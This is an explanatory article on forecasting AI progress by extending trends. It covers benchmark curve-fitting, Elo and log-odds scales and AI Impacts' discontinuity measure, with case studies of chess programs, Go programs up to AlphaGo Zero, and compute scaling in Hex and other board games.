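# Forecasting AI progress from trends: lessons from game-playing programs, protein structure prediction and benchmarks

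## What does it mean to forecast AI by extending a trend?

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past results and extending it into the future. In artificial intelligence (AI), the results are usually scores that successive systems reached on the same test, such as a chess rating or the share of exam questions answered correctly. Researchers also forecast AI by surveying experts, running prediction markets, and estimating how much computation a human-level system would need. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed all of these methods for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They list trend extrapolation's basis in observable data as a strength and its assumption of continuity as a weakness. Because of that assumption, the extended curve gives no warning of a breakthrough or a plateau.

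### From a set of scores to a date

The procedure has seven steps: choose a measure, choose what to plot it against, choose a scale, fit a curve, set a threshold, read off the date when the curve crosses the threshold, and state the uncertainty.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) goes through all seven explicitly. It forecasts how soon agents (language models that work through a task on a computer, running commands and editing files) will become strong programmers. Its main benchmark, or fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, is SWE-Bench Verified, which consists of real software faults to repair. The forecasts follow the frontier, meaning the models that no earlier model had beaten. Scores also depend on the software harness the model runs in. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks inside the simple harness that the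 team wrote and 62% inside the best public one, so the team made one forecast from the simple harness and another from the best public scores.

A forecaster can plot the score against calendar time, compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a system) or problem size. Calendar time is always available, and it combines the effects of everything that improves from year to year, including chips, budgets and algorithms. Compute is closer to a cause of progress, but getting a date from a compute trend requires a second forecast of how fast compute will grow. Problem size suits tasks with small versions that take few resources to study, such as a board game on smaller boards. Pimpale and colleagues used release dates because companies no longer publish the training compute of most frontier models.

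They fitted the curve in two stages. A straight line linked a model's release date to its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. An S-shaped curve then linked the rating to the benchmark score. They back-tested the method on 38 models and six other benchmarks by fitting it to earlier models and predicting the scores of later ones. The typical error (root mean square) was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for an S-curve that linked release date directly to score. Some test windows lasted only two months, so the back-test is weak evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

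Pimpale and colleagues set the threshold at 90%, which they called arbitrary. With the best public harnesses, the curve crossed it around March 2026. Resampling the data 10,000 times and refitting the curve gave a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027, with the longer tail on the late side. With the simple harness, the date was January 2028. The choice of harness therefore moved the forecast by 22 months, almost the width of the whole interval. The interval doesn't account for that choice, or for the possibility that the S-curve is the wrong curve. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that models that reason at length before answering were then new, and might outperform a trend fitted to older ones.

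### The Elo formula and the choice of scale

The Elo rating in the middle of that forecast comes from chess, and takes its name from Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master. The gap between two ratings gives the stronger player's chance of winning. The usual formula is

P(win) = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the gap. For 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316 and 1/1.316 is 0.76, so the stronger player can expect about 76% (strictly, 76% of the points, since a draw counts as half a win). FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, prints the same .76 in its conversion table for gaps of 198 to 206 points. Only gaps carry meaning. Add 500 points to every player and no prediction changes, which is why a rating from one pool of players means little in another.

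The formula can be rearranged as P/(1 − P) = 10^(d/400), where the left side is the odds of winning. Every 400 points multiplies those odds by ten, whatever the players' ratings. A steady rise in Elo against a fixed opponent is therefore a straight line in the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the same arithmetic applies to a benchmark if each question counts as a game that the model wins or loses.

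Suppose a benchmark score rises from 20% to 50% in a year. Here is how the two scales continue it:

| Years after the first score | Straight line | Line in log-odds | Odds on the log-odds line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 1 to 4 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | 110% | 94% | 16 to 1 |

The straight line adds 30 points a year, and the log-odds line multiplies the odds by four each year. Both give 80% after two years, so a third result of 80% would not help anyone choose between them. A year later, the straight line gives an impossible 110%, while the log-odds line gives odds of 16 to 1, which is 16/17, or 94%. The straight line reaches 99% about 1.6 years after the 50% score, and the log-odds line takes 3.3 years (log 99 divided by log 4).

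*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) derives an S-shape from the way language models produce answers, which gives a reason to expect one besides the need to stay under 100%. If an answer needs T tokens (fragments of words), and the model's average prediction error per token is L, the chance of getting them all right is roughly e^(−LT), treating the tokens as independent. L shrinks by a constant factor each time compute grows by a constant factor. If LT starts at 4 and halves repeatedly, accuracy rises from 2% to 14%, 37%, 61%, 78% and 88%. Multiplying compute by the same factor each time therefore produces small gains, then large ones, then small ones again. This is a Gompertz curve, which is S-shaped like the curve given by a straight line in log-odds, but asymmetric.

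Back-tests give the S-shape moderate support. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* fitted S-curves to total scores on two large benchmark collections, holding back the later scores as a test. Predictions across a tenfold increase in scale missed by 6 percentage points on average. But *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which compares S-curves with straight lines on the best score to date, finds that the straight line does better on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. The comparison used only ten data points for GSM8K and nine for MATH, and it penalises the S-curves for their extra parameters. With so few data points, a straight line can do better in the comparison and still predict scores above the maximum a year later.

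The floor and ceiling of a benchmark are often not 0% and 100%, so Epoch AI rescales scores to count random guessing as zero and the best attainable score as one. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with four options per question, guessing earns 25%, so GPT-3's 44% in 2020 was (44 − 25)/75, or about 25% of the available range. Faulty questions lower the ceiling. Epoch AI put the error rate in most of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, at 43%. With a ceiling of 57%, a raw score of 50% is 88% of the way up. The log-odds are infinite at exactly 0% or 100%, so researchers usually move such scores slightly inward before the transformation, as *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes.

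### When the choice of curve reverses the forecast

Other measures have no ceiling. The evaluation group METR tracks the time horizon of AI agents, which is the length of the tasks they complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) instead fitted an S-curve to the 15 frontier models in METR's data. The curve's steepest point, 6 June 2025, had already passed, which implied that growth would soon level off.

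The S-curve had a much smaller mean squared error than METR's exponential, 27 against 340, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures are not directly comparable. The errors are in raw task length, so a miss on the newest models, which have the longest horizons, outweighs all the earlier ones. METR had fitted its line to the logarithm of task length, which gives a doubling the same weight whether it comes early or late. Ge and colleagues offered their curve as evidence that the exponential forecast was fragile, and did not claim that it was a rigorous forecast.

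The predicted plateau did not appear. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists this curve first among its examples of flattening that people predicted too early, citing the next model released after the analysis. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight candidate curves to early data and scored them on later data. Progress had sped up relative to a straight line from 2023 on the logarithm of the time horizon and on two of three other measures. The best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and a shallower one for the rest. Several other accelerating curves did about as well on any single measure, so the test could rule out a steady pace on the three measures that sped up but could not determine the new pace.

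When a forecaster doesn't know why a trend holds, Astral Codex Ten suggests defaulting to Lindy's Law and expecting the trend to last about as long again as it already has. In the law's simplest form, a trend that has run for t years has a t/(t + x) chance of running at least x more. A seven-year-old trend therefore has a 22% chance (1 − 7/9) of breaking within two years and an even chance of lasting at least another seven. A forecaster who knows something about the causes, such as which data centres are planned, should let that knowledge override the default.

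### Measuring a jump in years

New results seldom fall exactly on the trend line, and a gap in raw units means little to people outside the field. The research group AI Impacts measures this gap in years. It calls an advance well above the past trend a discontinuity, and calculates its size as the number of years the advance would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years it actually took. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a made-up example in which a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development then raises it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

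The size of the discontinuity depends on the assumed trend. If the same measure had been growing exponentially, by a third of one per cent a year (2 units on 600), it would have needed about 86 years to reach 800, and the discontinuity would be 81 years. AI Impacts chooses between a linear and an exponential trend by judgement, leaning towards the exponential in ambiguous cases. It calls jumps of ten years or more substantial and jumps of a hundred years or more large, and it calls a jump robust only if the earlier record was regular enough to make the departure clear. If a measure stands still for a century and then suddenly catches up with its trend, the discontinuity is zero.

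Measures that start from zero need separate treatment. As AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* notes, the first scooter of a new make represents infinitely many years of progress in the number of such scooters, but this is of no interest. The same page puts a 2007 jump in computer-chess ratings at a little over five years of progress, below the ten-year bar. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten robust jumps of more than a century of progress each, though these came from a deliberate search for such cases.

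### Three forecasts that people confuse

A fitted curve forecasts the next score on the same test. Reading it as a forecast of ability also requires an assumption about the test's units. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that the designers' choice of tasks stretches some parts of a benchmark's scale and squeezes others. On a 300-problem test, a 20-point jump might mean that general mathematical skill has improved greatly, or that one new trick solved 60 similar problems. Lizka trusts Elo ratings and time horizons more, because their units mean something by themselves. The essay on the missing y-axis disputes even that, arguing that if hours of task length measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would exceed all earlier progress combined. Combining many benchmarks into one underlying capability scale, as in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*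 (2025), does not resolve the objection. The objection matters little for a forecast of the score itself, but it is a strong reason to doubt claims such as "halfway to human level".

Predicting success on a harder version of a task requires a separate forecast. By 2024 several frontier models had passed 86% on MMLU. OpenAI's o1, released that year, got roughly 8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of questions, and the MMLU trend could not have predicted that score. The low first score was also little reason to expect slow progress, since Sarma and colleagues report 37% for Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does a little, but a poor one for tasks it cannot do at all, because scores that stay at zero provide no trend to extend.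 A 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, has no entry for programming, mathematics or image generation.

Real-world usefulness is further off still. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates: when a capability first exists, when people have built it into widely used products, and when it measurably changes productivity or employment. Electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so past delays are an uncertain guide. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. The forecasting survey in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* asks about benchmark scores and real-world impact in separate questions.

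Games and protein structure prediction are good tests of trend forecasting because they have long records and clear scores, such as a rating, a win rate, or the closeness of a predicted structure to the measured one. Anyone can cut the record off at a past year, extend the trend from there, and compare the forecast with what happened.

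## Did the strength of chess and Go programs follow a predictable line?

The longest careful record of playing strength comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF). It ran thousands of games between chess programs on standard hardware and published their Elo ratings until the end of 2023. The top program's rating rose from 1631 at the end of 1984 to 3502 at the end of 2018, an average of 55 points a year. At that rate, under the Elo formula, each year's top program would be expected to score about 58% against the previous year's. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, used several other rating lists and found gains of about 50 points a year over four decades.

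AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* treats the Swedish record as a straight line and finds no jump equal to ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018. The biggest rise came in 2008, when the leader's rating went from 2935 to 3238. Progress from 1984 to 2007 averaged 56.7 points a year, so this 303-point rise equaled 5.3 years of progress. Subtracting the year it took leaves a discontinuity of 4.3 years, which the page reports as four. The other AI Impacts figure, a little over five years for a jump in 2007, probably differs only because it does not subtract that year.

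Grace points out that the Swedish association moved at that time to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, which raised the average program's rating by 120 points. A strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, also took the lead on the association's list. Two other rating lists jumped at about the same time without changing their hardware, so the new program must account for part of the rise. Subtracting the 120 points leaves a rise of 183 points in one year, which is still more than three years of progress at the usual rate.

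How well would the line have worked as a forecast? Suppose that someone at the end of 2007 had drawn a straight line through the 1984 and 2007 ratings and extended it:

| End of year | Forecast | Actual leader | Actual minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2992 | 3238 | +246 |
| 2013 | 3275 | 3241 | −34 |
| 2018 | 3559 | 3502 | −57 |
| 2023 | 3842 | 3586 | −256 |

The forecast was far off in its first year, but it became more accurate because the leading program's rating hardly changed between 2008 and 2013. After eleven years, it was off by only one year's progress. The top rating then levelled off, and by 2023 the leading program was four and a half years behind the forecast.

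Extending the line also assumes that computers will keep improving. From 2001 to 2007 the top-rated programs all ran on the same type of machine, and the top rating rose by 38 points a year. From 2008 to 2016 they all ran on a second type, and the top rating rose by 16 points a year. The long-run average of 55 points a year depended on occasional moves to new machines. Grace estimates, from noisy evidence, that hardware accounted for about half of all progress in chess.

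The trend in chess strength changed little when programs adopted neural networks. In a written discussion among the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Eliezer Yudkowsky in September 2021, Christiano asked Yudkowsky to guess what the graph of chess strength looked like. Yudkowsky expected a small jump for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, then a levelling off, then another jump for DeepMind's neural-network programs. On the Swedish list, the first top-ranked program to evaluate positions with a neural network was Stockfish 12, in 2020. Its rating was 44 points above that of the previous year's leader, a smaller gain than average. Christiano had warned that the first such program might not show the full effect, but the top rating rose only 13 more points over the next three years.

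### Forecasting the first computer champion

In 1990 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by the end of the decade. In a magazine column from about early 1993, he gave the ratings behind the prediction. The best machine of 1990, HiTech, stood at 2400 and the human champion at 2800. By the time of the column, a newer machine from Carnegie Mellon University had reached 2600. The human rating changes slowly, so a forecaster can treat it as a fixed threshold and divide the gap by the yearly gain:

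| Starting point | Points a year | Reaches 2800 |
|---|---|---|
| HiTech, 2400 in 1990 | 40 | 2000 |
| HiTech, 2400 in 1990 | 50 | 1998 |
| Carnegie Mellon's newer machine, 2600 in early 1993 | 50 | 1997 |
| Swedish list leader, 2138 at the end of 1990 | 62 (its average since 1985) | 2001 |
| Swedish list leader, 2138 at the end of 1990 | 85 (its average since 1984) | 1998 |

L. Stephen Coles calculated the rate of 40 in 1994 for the years since 1960, and the rate of 50 is Grace's, so the first three rows use some hindsight. In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) drew a longer line, from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997, which is 46 a year.

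Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997. Kurzweil was right, and the first three rows come within three years of the match. His prediction was fairly undemanding, since any rate of at least 40 points a year would have made it come true. But it named an event and a deadline in advance, and the deadline was roughly right.

The last two rows look almost as good, but they forecast the ratings of programs that the Swedish association tested on ordinary computers, and Deep Blue was a special machine. The top program on the Swedish list was rated only 2418 in 1997, and the list did not reach 2800 until 2004. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) also notes that winning a short match does not prove a higher rating. It dates superhuman chess to 2006, when a program on the Swedish list, rated 2902, first passed the highest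 rating any human had reached, Kasparov's 2851. The two dates for computers overtaking humans at chess, 1997 and 2006, are nine years apart. The last two rows also show how sensitive a forecast from a short record can be, since leaving out one early year, 1984, moves the date by three years.

### Go before AlphaGo

Go players instead measure a difference in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start to make the contest even. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for beginners down to 1 kyu, then up from 1-dan for stronger players. One amateur rank equals about one stone. Professionals have their own dan ranks, from 1 to 9, which are much closer together. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* counts each professional rank as a third of a stone and treats the top professional rank as equal to amateur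 9-dan.

Grace found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. The early evidence is poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments, and much of it consists of informed guesses by programmers and players. The Ing challenge, which offered prizes to programs for beating strong young players with ever smaller handicaps, provides more reliable evidence up to 2000. Programs in the challenge improved by slightly under a stone a year on average, but progress was uneven. The record handicap fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year and did not fall in three other years.

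Monte Carlo tree search, a new method for Go programs, appeared in 2006. A program using it plays thousands of fast, partly random games to the end from the current position, and increasingly concentrates on the moves that win most often. According to computer-go.info, faster processors had done little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, but the new method let programs benefit from them again. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) records that a program called Zen19 then rose on the internet server KGS from 1-dan in 2009 to 3-dan, 4-dan and, in 2012, 5-dan.

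According to the same blog post, the researcher John Tromp, then a player of about 1-dan strength, bet $1,000 in 1997 that no Go program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. He won the bet by beating a program 4–0 in 2010, but Zen19 beat him 3–1 in January 2012.

Zen's 5-dan rank on KGS may overstate its strength. Commenters under the post argued that the rank came partly from fast games, in which humans blunder and programs do not, and that 5-dan on KGS matched only about 3-dan in European tournaments. The post's author rejected the first point, because one version of Zen also held 5-dan at slower games, but accepted the second. On a trend line of one stone a year, a difference of two ranks shifts any predicted date by two years.

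In March 2012 another Zen account reached 6-dan, and an online Go forum held a poll on how long a program would take to hold 7-dan consistently. Of the 27 voters in *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), 22 chose two years or less. They were wrong, since even in January 2016, almost four years later, an experimental version of Zen held 7-dan only briefly.

Progress had stalled soon after the poll. In *見通せない向こう側になにかがありそう*, a column for a Japanese computing magazine, the professional player O Meien (2013) wrote that programs had gained about a stone a year since adopting the Monte Carlo method but had come no closer to the top players in the past year. Araki's (2017) doctoral thesis on computer Go, *囲碁に対する2つの情報工学的アプローチ*, says that programs hardly improved from about 2012 to 2015. Handicap games against professionals show the same pattern. Programs won games with four extra stones in 2012 and 2013.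 In March 2015 they still won with four against the veteran champion Cho Chikun, but lost clearly with three.

### Yamashita's four years and Coulom's ten

Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer, extended the trend in 2011 and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in four years. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, guessed in *Wired* magazine in 2014 that it would take another ten years. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, in March 2016. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written on the eve of that match, Brundage (2016) counts Yamashita's prediction as one year off. Coulom's was eight years off. If the date is instead 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked Ke Jie, Yamashita was off by two years and Coulom by seven.

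A simple calculation gives much the same date as Yamashita's. If Zen was 5-dan in 2012 and the best professionals were level with an amateur 9-dan, the gap was four stones. Improving by one stone a year, Zen would close it in 2016. If Zen was only 3-dan, the date would be 2018.

Yamashita's successful forecast is less impressive than it looks, though, because the programs did not stay on the line in between. In March 2015, after three years of almost no progress, they were still more than three stones behind. Extending the old rate of a stone a year from there would have given 2018 or 2019, and a forecaster who used only the most recent results would have had no progress to extend. Brundage concedes that Yamashita would probably have changed the date if he had forecast again in 2015. Coulom's pessimism was reasonable given the latest results, and many people shared it. *ディープラーニングを用いたコンピュータ囲碁*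 (2016), a Japanese article on AlphaGo, says that people had thought beating a professional without a handicap was still about ten years away.

Brundage notes that nobody had polled experts systematically and that some were more optimistic. Michael Bowling, who had led work on computer poker, told him in early 2015 that Go programs would become superhuman within five years. Around the same time, a gathering of game-AI specialists agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress.

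### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two kinds of neural network. The policy network takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind trained it to predict the moves of strong human players in games from KGS, then improved it by having it play against itself. The value network takes a position and estimates who will win. DeepMind trained it on positions from self-play games and the results of those games.

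During a match, AlphaGo builds a tree of possible continuations. On each pass, it works down the tree from the current position, preferring moves that the policy network rates as likely or that have led to good results so far, with a bonus for moves it has seldom tried. When it reaches a new position, it combines the value network's estimate with the result of one fast game played out from there, and uses the combined figure to update every move on the path. After many thousands of these passes, it plays the move it has examined most often. With the policy network to suggest moves and the value network to evaluate positions, the search does not have to consider every legal move or play each line out many times.

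In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in all five formal games, though Fan won two of five informal games at a faster pace. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016. AlphaGo won four of five games against Lee Sedol that March and beat Ke Jie in a three-game match in May 2017. In October 2017 DeepMind published a version that had learned only from games against itself. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that this version won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten Ke Jie. By the Elo formula, that is a gap of about 360 points (400 × log₁₀(89/11)).

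### How much came from hardware, data and staff?

AlphaGo had far more computing power than any Go program before it. The table gives the numbers of ordinary processors (CPUs) and graphics processors (GPUs), which suit neural networks:

| Program | CPUs | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | about 36 at most | 0 |
| Facebook's darkfmcts3, largest version | 8 | 64 |
| AlphaGo, smallest version | 48 | 1 |
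| AlphaGo, main single-machine version | 48 | 8 |
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui | 1,202 | 176 |
| AlphaGo, largest version | 1,920 | 280 |

At one computer Go event in November 2014, the programs had run on laptops with two cores.

Brundage argues that the jump shrinks once these differences come into the comparison. In DeepMind's own tests, changes in hardware alone moved AlphaGo from an Elo rating of around 2200 to well over 3000, or from amateur to professional strength. With a single GPU, it was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest version of Zen, which also used neural networks. Comparing the largest AlphaGo with Crazy Stone therefore mixes two questions: how strong a program can be on a small budget, and how strong it can be on a huge one. (Brundage also used the hardware tests to project AlphaGo's strength against Lee Sedol.)

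Data and staff also mattered. AlphaGo learned from a large collection of KGS games, and Brundage suspected that other programs had learned from less data. Between 15 and 20 people worked on AlphaGo, including experts in computer Go, whereas individuals, pairs or small university groups had written nearly all the earlier programs. Forecasters cannot predict what a large company will achieve from a trend set by hobbyists and academics in the same field.

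Grace reports that each doubling of computation adds around 100 Elo points, with smaller gains as programs get stronger. Going from 36 CPUs to 1,202 is about five doublings, so the extra processors would have added at most 500 points to the older programs' ratings. That is a large part of AlphaGo's lead in 2015, but much less than the lead its successors soon had.

Brundage's argument works better as an explanation of the Fan Hui match than as a guide to forecasting, because a forecaster would have needed to know in 2014 that Google was about to spend this much on Go. Brundage suggests that forecasters make several projections for different levels of money, data and effort, and switch between them when a big new project starts, but nobody was doing this for Go.

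Later progress undermined the adjustment for data. Brundage wrote that a program trained by self-play alone would be more impressive, and the October 2017 version of AlphaGo was trained that way. In January 2017 the blogger Sarah Constantin, who cited Brundage, had concluded that deep learning had not clearly beaten the trend in either chess or Go. Her conclusion about Go held for nine months, until that version of AlphaGo appeared. The only deep-learning chess program in her comparison, Giraffe, had a rating of 2412, about the level of the late 1990s.

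### How far ahead of the trend?

In the September 2021 discussion, Christiano estimated how far Go programs had jumped ahead of the trend, and revised the estimate several times that day. The first estimate measured strength in stones. The best programs of 2012 were at 4-dan or 5-dan. About four years later, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four to five stones stronger, with one stone of that due to hardware, so it was roughly on the earlier trend of one stone a year. The best later version was about eight stones stronger than the one that beat Fan Hui, which put it seven to ten stones ahead of the trend. Christiano attributed about three of those stones to computing power, and so first estimated that this version was about six years ahead of schedule, but soon lowered that to five.

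Christiano then repeated the sum in Elo points. DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 points above the program of 2012. At an earlier rate of about 200 points a year,

3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress,

and since only five years had passed, the system was 16 − 5 = 11 years ahead. Christiano took off at least two years for the hardware used during play. He also allowed for the way that ratings from games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences at the top. That gave seven to nine years, and a later note settled on ten as the best guess.

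Christiano calls the system AlphaZero, but the figure he links to is from DeepMind's 2017 *Nature* paper on AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program that beat the version of AlphaGo that played Ke Jie. AlphaZero is a later DeepMind program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. The five years in the sum, 2012 to 2017, also suggest that he means AlphaGo Zero.

The answer depends heavily on the earlier rate, which nobody knows precisely. DeepMind's conversion makes one stone worth 230 Elo points, so a stone a year is 230 points a year, rather than 200. Zen's four ranks in three years would be 307. Before any allowance for hardware, the results are:

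| Earlier rate (Elo points a year) | Years of progress in 3,200 points | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (Christiano) | 16.0 | 11.0 |
| 230 (one stone a year) | 13.9 | 8.9 |
| 307 (Zen, 2009 to 2012) | 10.4 | 5.4 |

Only the jump in the first row exceeds ten years, the threshold at which AI Impacts calls a jump substantial. Calculating the rate from the flat years after 2012 would make the jump far larger than in any row.

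Yudkowsky distrusted measuring Go progress in handicap stones. He said that Elo was the obvious measure, and that anyone who converts it to another unit after seeing the result may have searched for one that makes the jump look predictable. He asked what the chess record would look like in handicap pawns, and whether professional ranks were close together in Elo as well as in stones. He also thought that going from amateur 5-dan to the top of the professional ranks in four years was an enormous leap, and doubted that the earlier programs had been 5-dan.

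Christiano gave two replies. By "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, the difference that one stone makes between amateurs, so the unit did not shrink at the top. And nobody had drawn the Go graph with hindsight, because it dated from 2014. (Grace's report, where the graph appears, is in fact from December 2013.)

The second reply is a good one for the old trend. Grace published the rate of a stone a year more than two years before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, so she could not have chosen it to make AlphaGo look ordinary. But Yudkowsky was right that it mattered how progress was measured. Christiano's estimate doubled from five years to ten when he recalculated it directly in Elo, and he admitted that the first version had understated the gap. He also chose the rate of 200 points a year in 2021, when the result was known, although this choice made the jump look bigger and so worked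 against his own side.

The two views barely disagree in practice about when a program would beat the best humans, because the old line predicted that date to within a year or two. They differ over how to regard the later progress, which the same line misdated by five to eleven years. A forecast only of when computers would overtake people would have missed that progress, because top professionals were only a few stones stronger than the programs of 2012, while AlphaGo Zero was about a dozen stones stronger than those programs.

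## Can results on small games and small budgets predict results on large ones?

Forecasters who plot strength against compute don't need to predict how much anyone will spend. They can measure the curve in small experiments, then extend it to budgets or problems they have not tried.

Brundage used AlphaGo's results on small computing budgets to estimate its strength in the match against Lee Sedol. In DeepMind's hardware tests, the program had taken two seconds a move. Brundage plotted its Elo rating against the number of graphics processors and extended the trend to the equivalent of about five minutes a move, closer to the pace of the match. The trend reached about 3500, roughly Lee Sedol's level.

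Five minutes of thinking time allows 150 times as much calculation as two seconds, which is 7.2 doublings. Starting from 3000, near the top of DeepMind's tests, the program would need about 70 points per doubling to reach 3500, less than Grace's estimate of around 100. Brundage assumed that the returns to hardware would stay about the same at higher skill levels, but said they might not. AlphaGo won the match, but DeepMind had also improved the program since the tests, so we can't tell from the result whether extra thinking time alone would have been enough.

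### Hex on boards of three to nine rows

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used the board game Hex to extrapolate to larger problems as well as larger budgets. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are the same on a board of any size. The program MoHex can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones set MoHex's rating to zero, so a negative rating shows how far a player is from perfect.

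Jones used AlphaZero's combination of self-play and tree search to train about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks varied in depth, width and length of training. Including copies saved during training, there were 2,800 players, which played about 700 million games to establish their ratings. All the training took about 500 hours of graphics-card time, which is very little by the standards of the field.

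For each board, Jones recorded the best rating that any model reached with each amount of training compute. On a logarithmic compute scale, this rating starts flat at the level of random play, climbs in a straight line, and stops at zero. The formula for the climb is

Elo = 510 log₁₀(C) − 430n − 4400

where C is the number of operations used in training and n is the number of rows. Any result above zero counts as zero, because nobody can do better than perfect play.

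With 10^15 operations, for example, the formula gives a rating of +240 on a 7×7 board, which means perfect play. The same budget gives −190 on 8×8 and −620 on 9×9, which correspond to expected scores of 25% and just under 3% against a perfect opponent.

The 510 in the formula means that ten times more compute adds about 500 Elo points. Setting the rating to zero gives the compute needed for perfect play:

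log₁₀(C) = (430n + 4400)/510

Each extra row multiplies the compute needed by about 7 (10^(430/510)). A 9×9 board needs 10^16.2 operations (8270/510 = 16.2), and an 11×11 board would need about 49 times as many, or 10^17.9. Jones's fastest run on 9×9 came within 50 points of perfect play in just under three hours on one graphics card. If the time grew in proportion to the operations, 11×11 would take about six days. Jones did not test boards larger than 9×9, where MoHex could no longer provide a perfect opponent for comparison.

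### How reliable is the Hex forecast?

Jones tested the formula within the range of board sizes studied by fitting it to the smaller boards and predicting results on the larger ones. The error was small from the start and fell exponentially as the fit included more small boards. This is good evidence that the formula can predict results on boards one or two rows larger. It is a little weaker than the evidence from a true forecast, because Jones chose the shape of the curve after trying straight lines and S-curves on the data.

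A second fit in the paper's appendix shows how quickly the uncertainty grows. Elo ratings assume that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a predictable margin, which is not true of every game. To check that this had not distorted the results, Jones rated every player again using only its games against one top player. The pattern was similar but noisier, and the coefficients became 600, −590 and −4700. Here is the compute that each fit implies for perfect play:

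| Board | Main fit | Second fit | Second fit divided by main fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 10^16.22 | 10^16.68 | 2.9 |
| 11×11 | 10^17.90 | 10^18.65 | 5.6 |
| 13×13 | 10^19.59 | 10^20.62 | 10.7 |

Under the second fit, each row costs 9.6 times more compute instead of 7. The two fits describe the same trained models, and they differ by a factor of three on the largest board that Jones tested. Four rows further on, they differ by a factor of eleven. (The paper's summary has a slip too: it says that the compute needed to improve on random play at all rises fourfold per row, but the coefficients of the main fit imply about twofold.)

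Jones also varied how much the trained players searched before each move. On the 9×9 board, a player with ten times more training needed only about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well. But for any one network, strength followed an S-curve as search increased, so more search eventually stopped helping. This is a reason to doubt Brundage's constant returns, although the two games and the network sizes are very different.

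### The same shape with a different slope

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) repeated the compute experiment on two other board games, Connect Four and Pentago. Elo again rose linearly with the logarithm of compute until the players approached perfect play. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* cites the same relationship in the historical records of chess and Go programs, which used many different methods.

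A straight line of this kind means that playing strength, defined so that a player twice as strong as another has 2-to-1 odds against it, grows as a power of compute. The exponent is the Elo gain per tenfold increase in compute, divided by 400. It differed greatly between games, including a third one, Oware, in which players capture seeds from pits:

| Game | Exponent | Elo per tenfold compute | Expected score with twice the opponent's compute |
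|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | about 1.3 | 510 | 71% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% |
| Oware | 0.37 | 148 | 56% |

Jones noticed that a Hex player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of the time. The same win rate arises in a simple contest where each player draws a quantity of random numbers proportional to its compute and the highest number wins. Jones wondered whether playing Hex might similarly amount to drawing from a pool of strategies, and whether other games would behave the same way. In the other games, the player with twice the compute wins well under two-thirds of the time, so the idea does not generalise.

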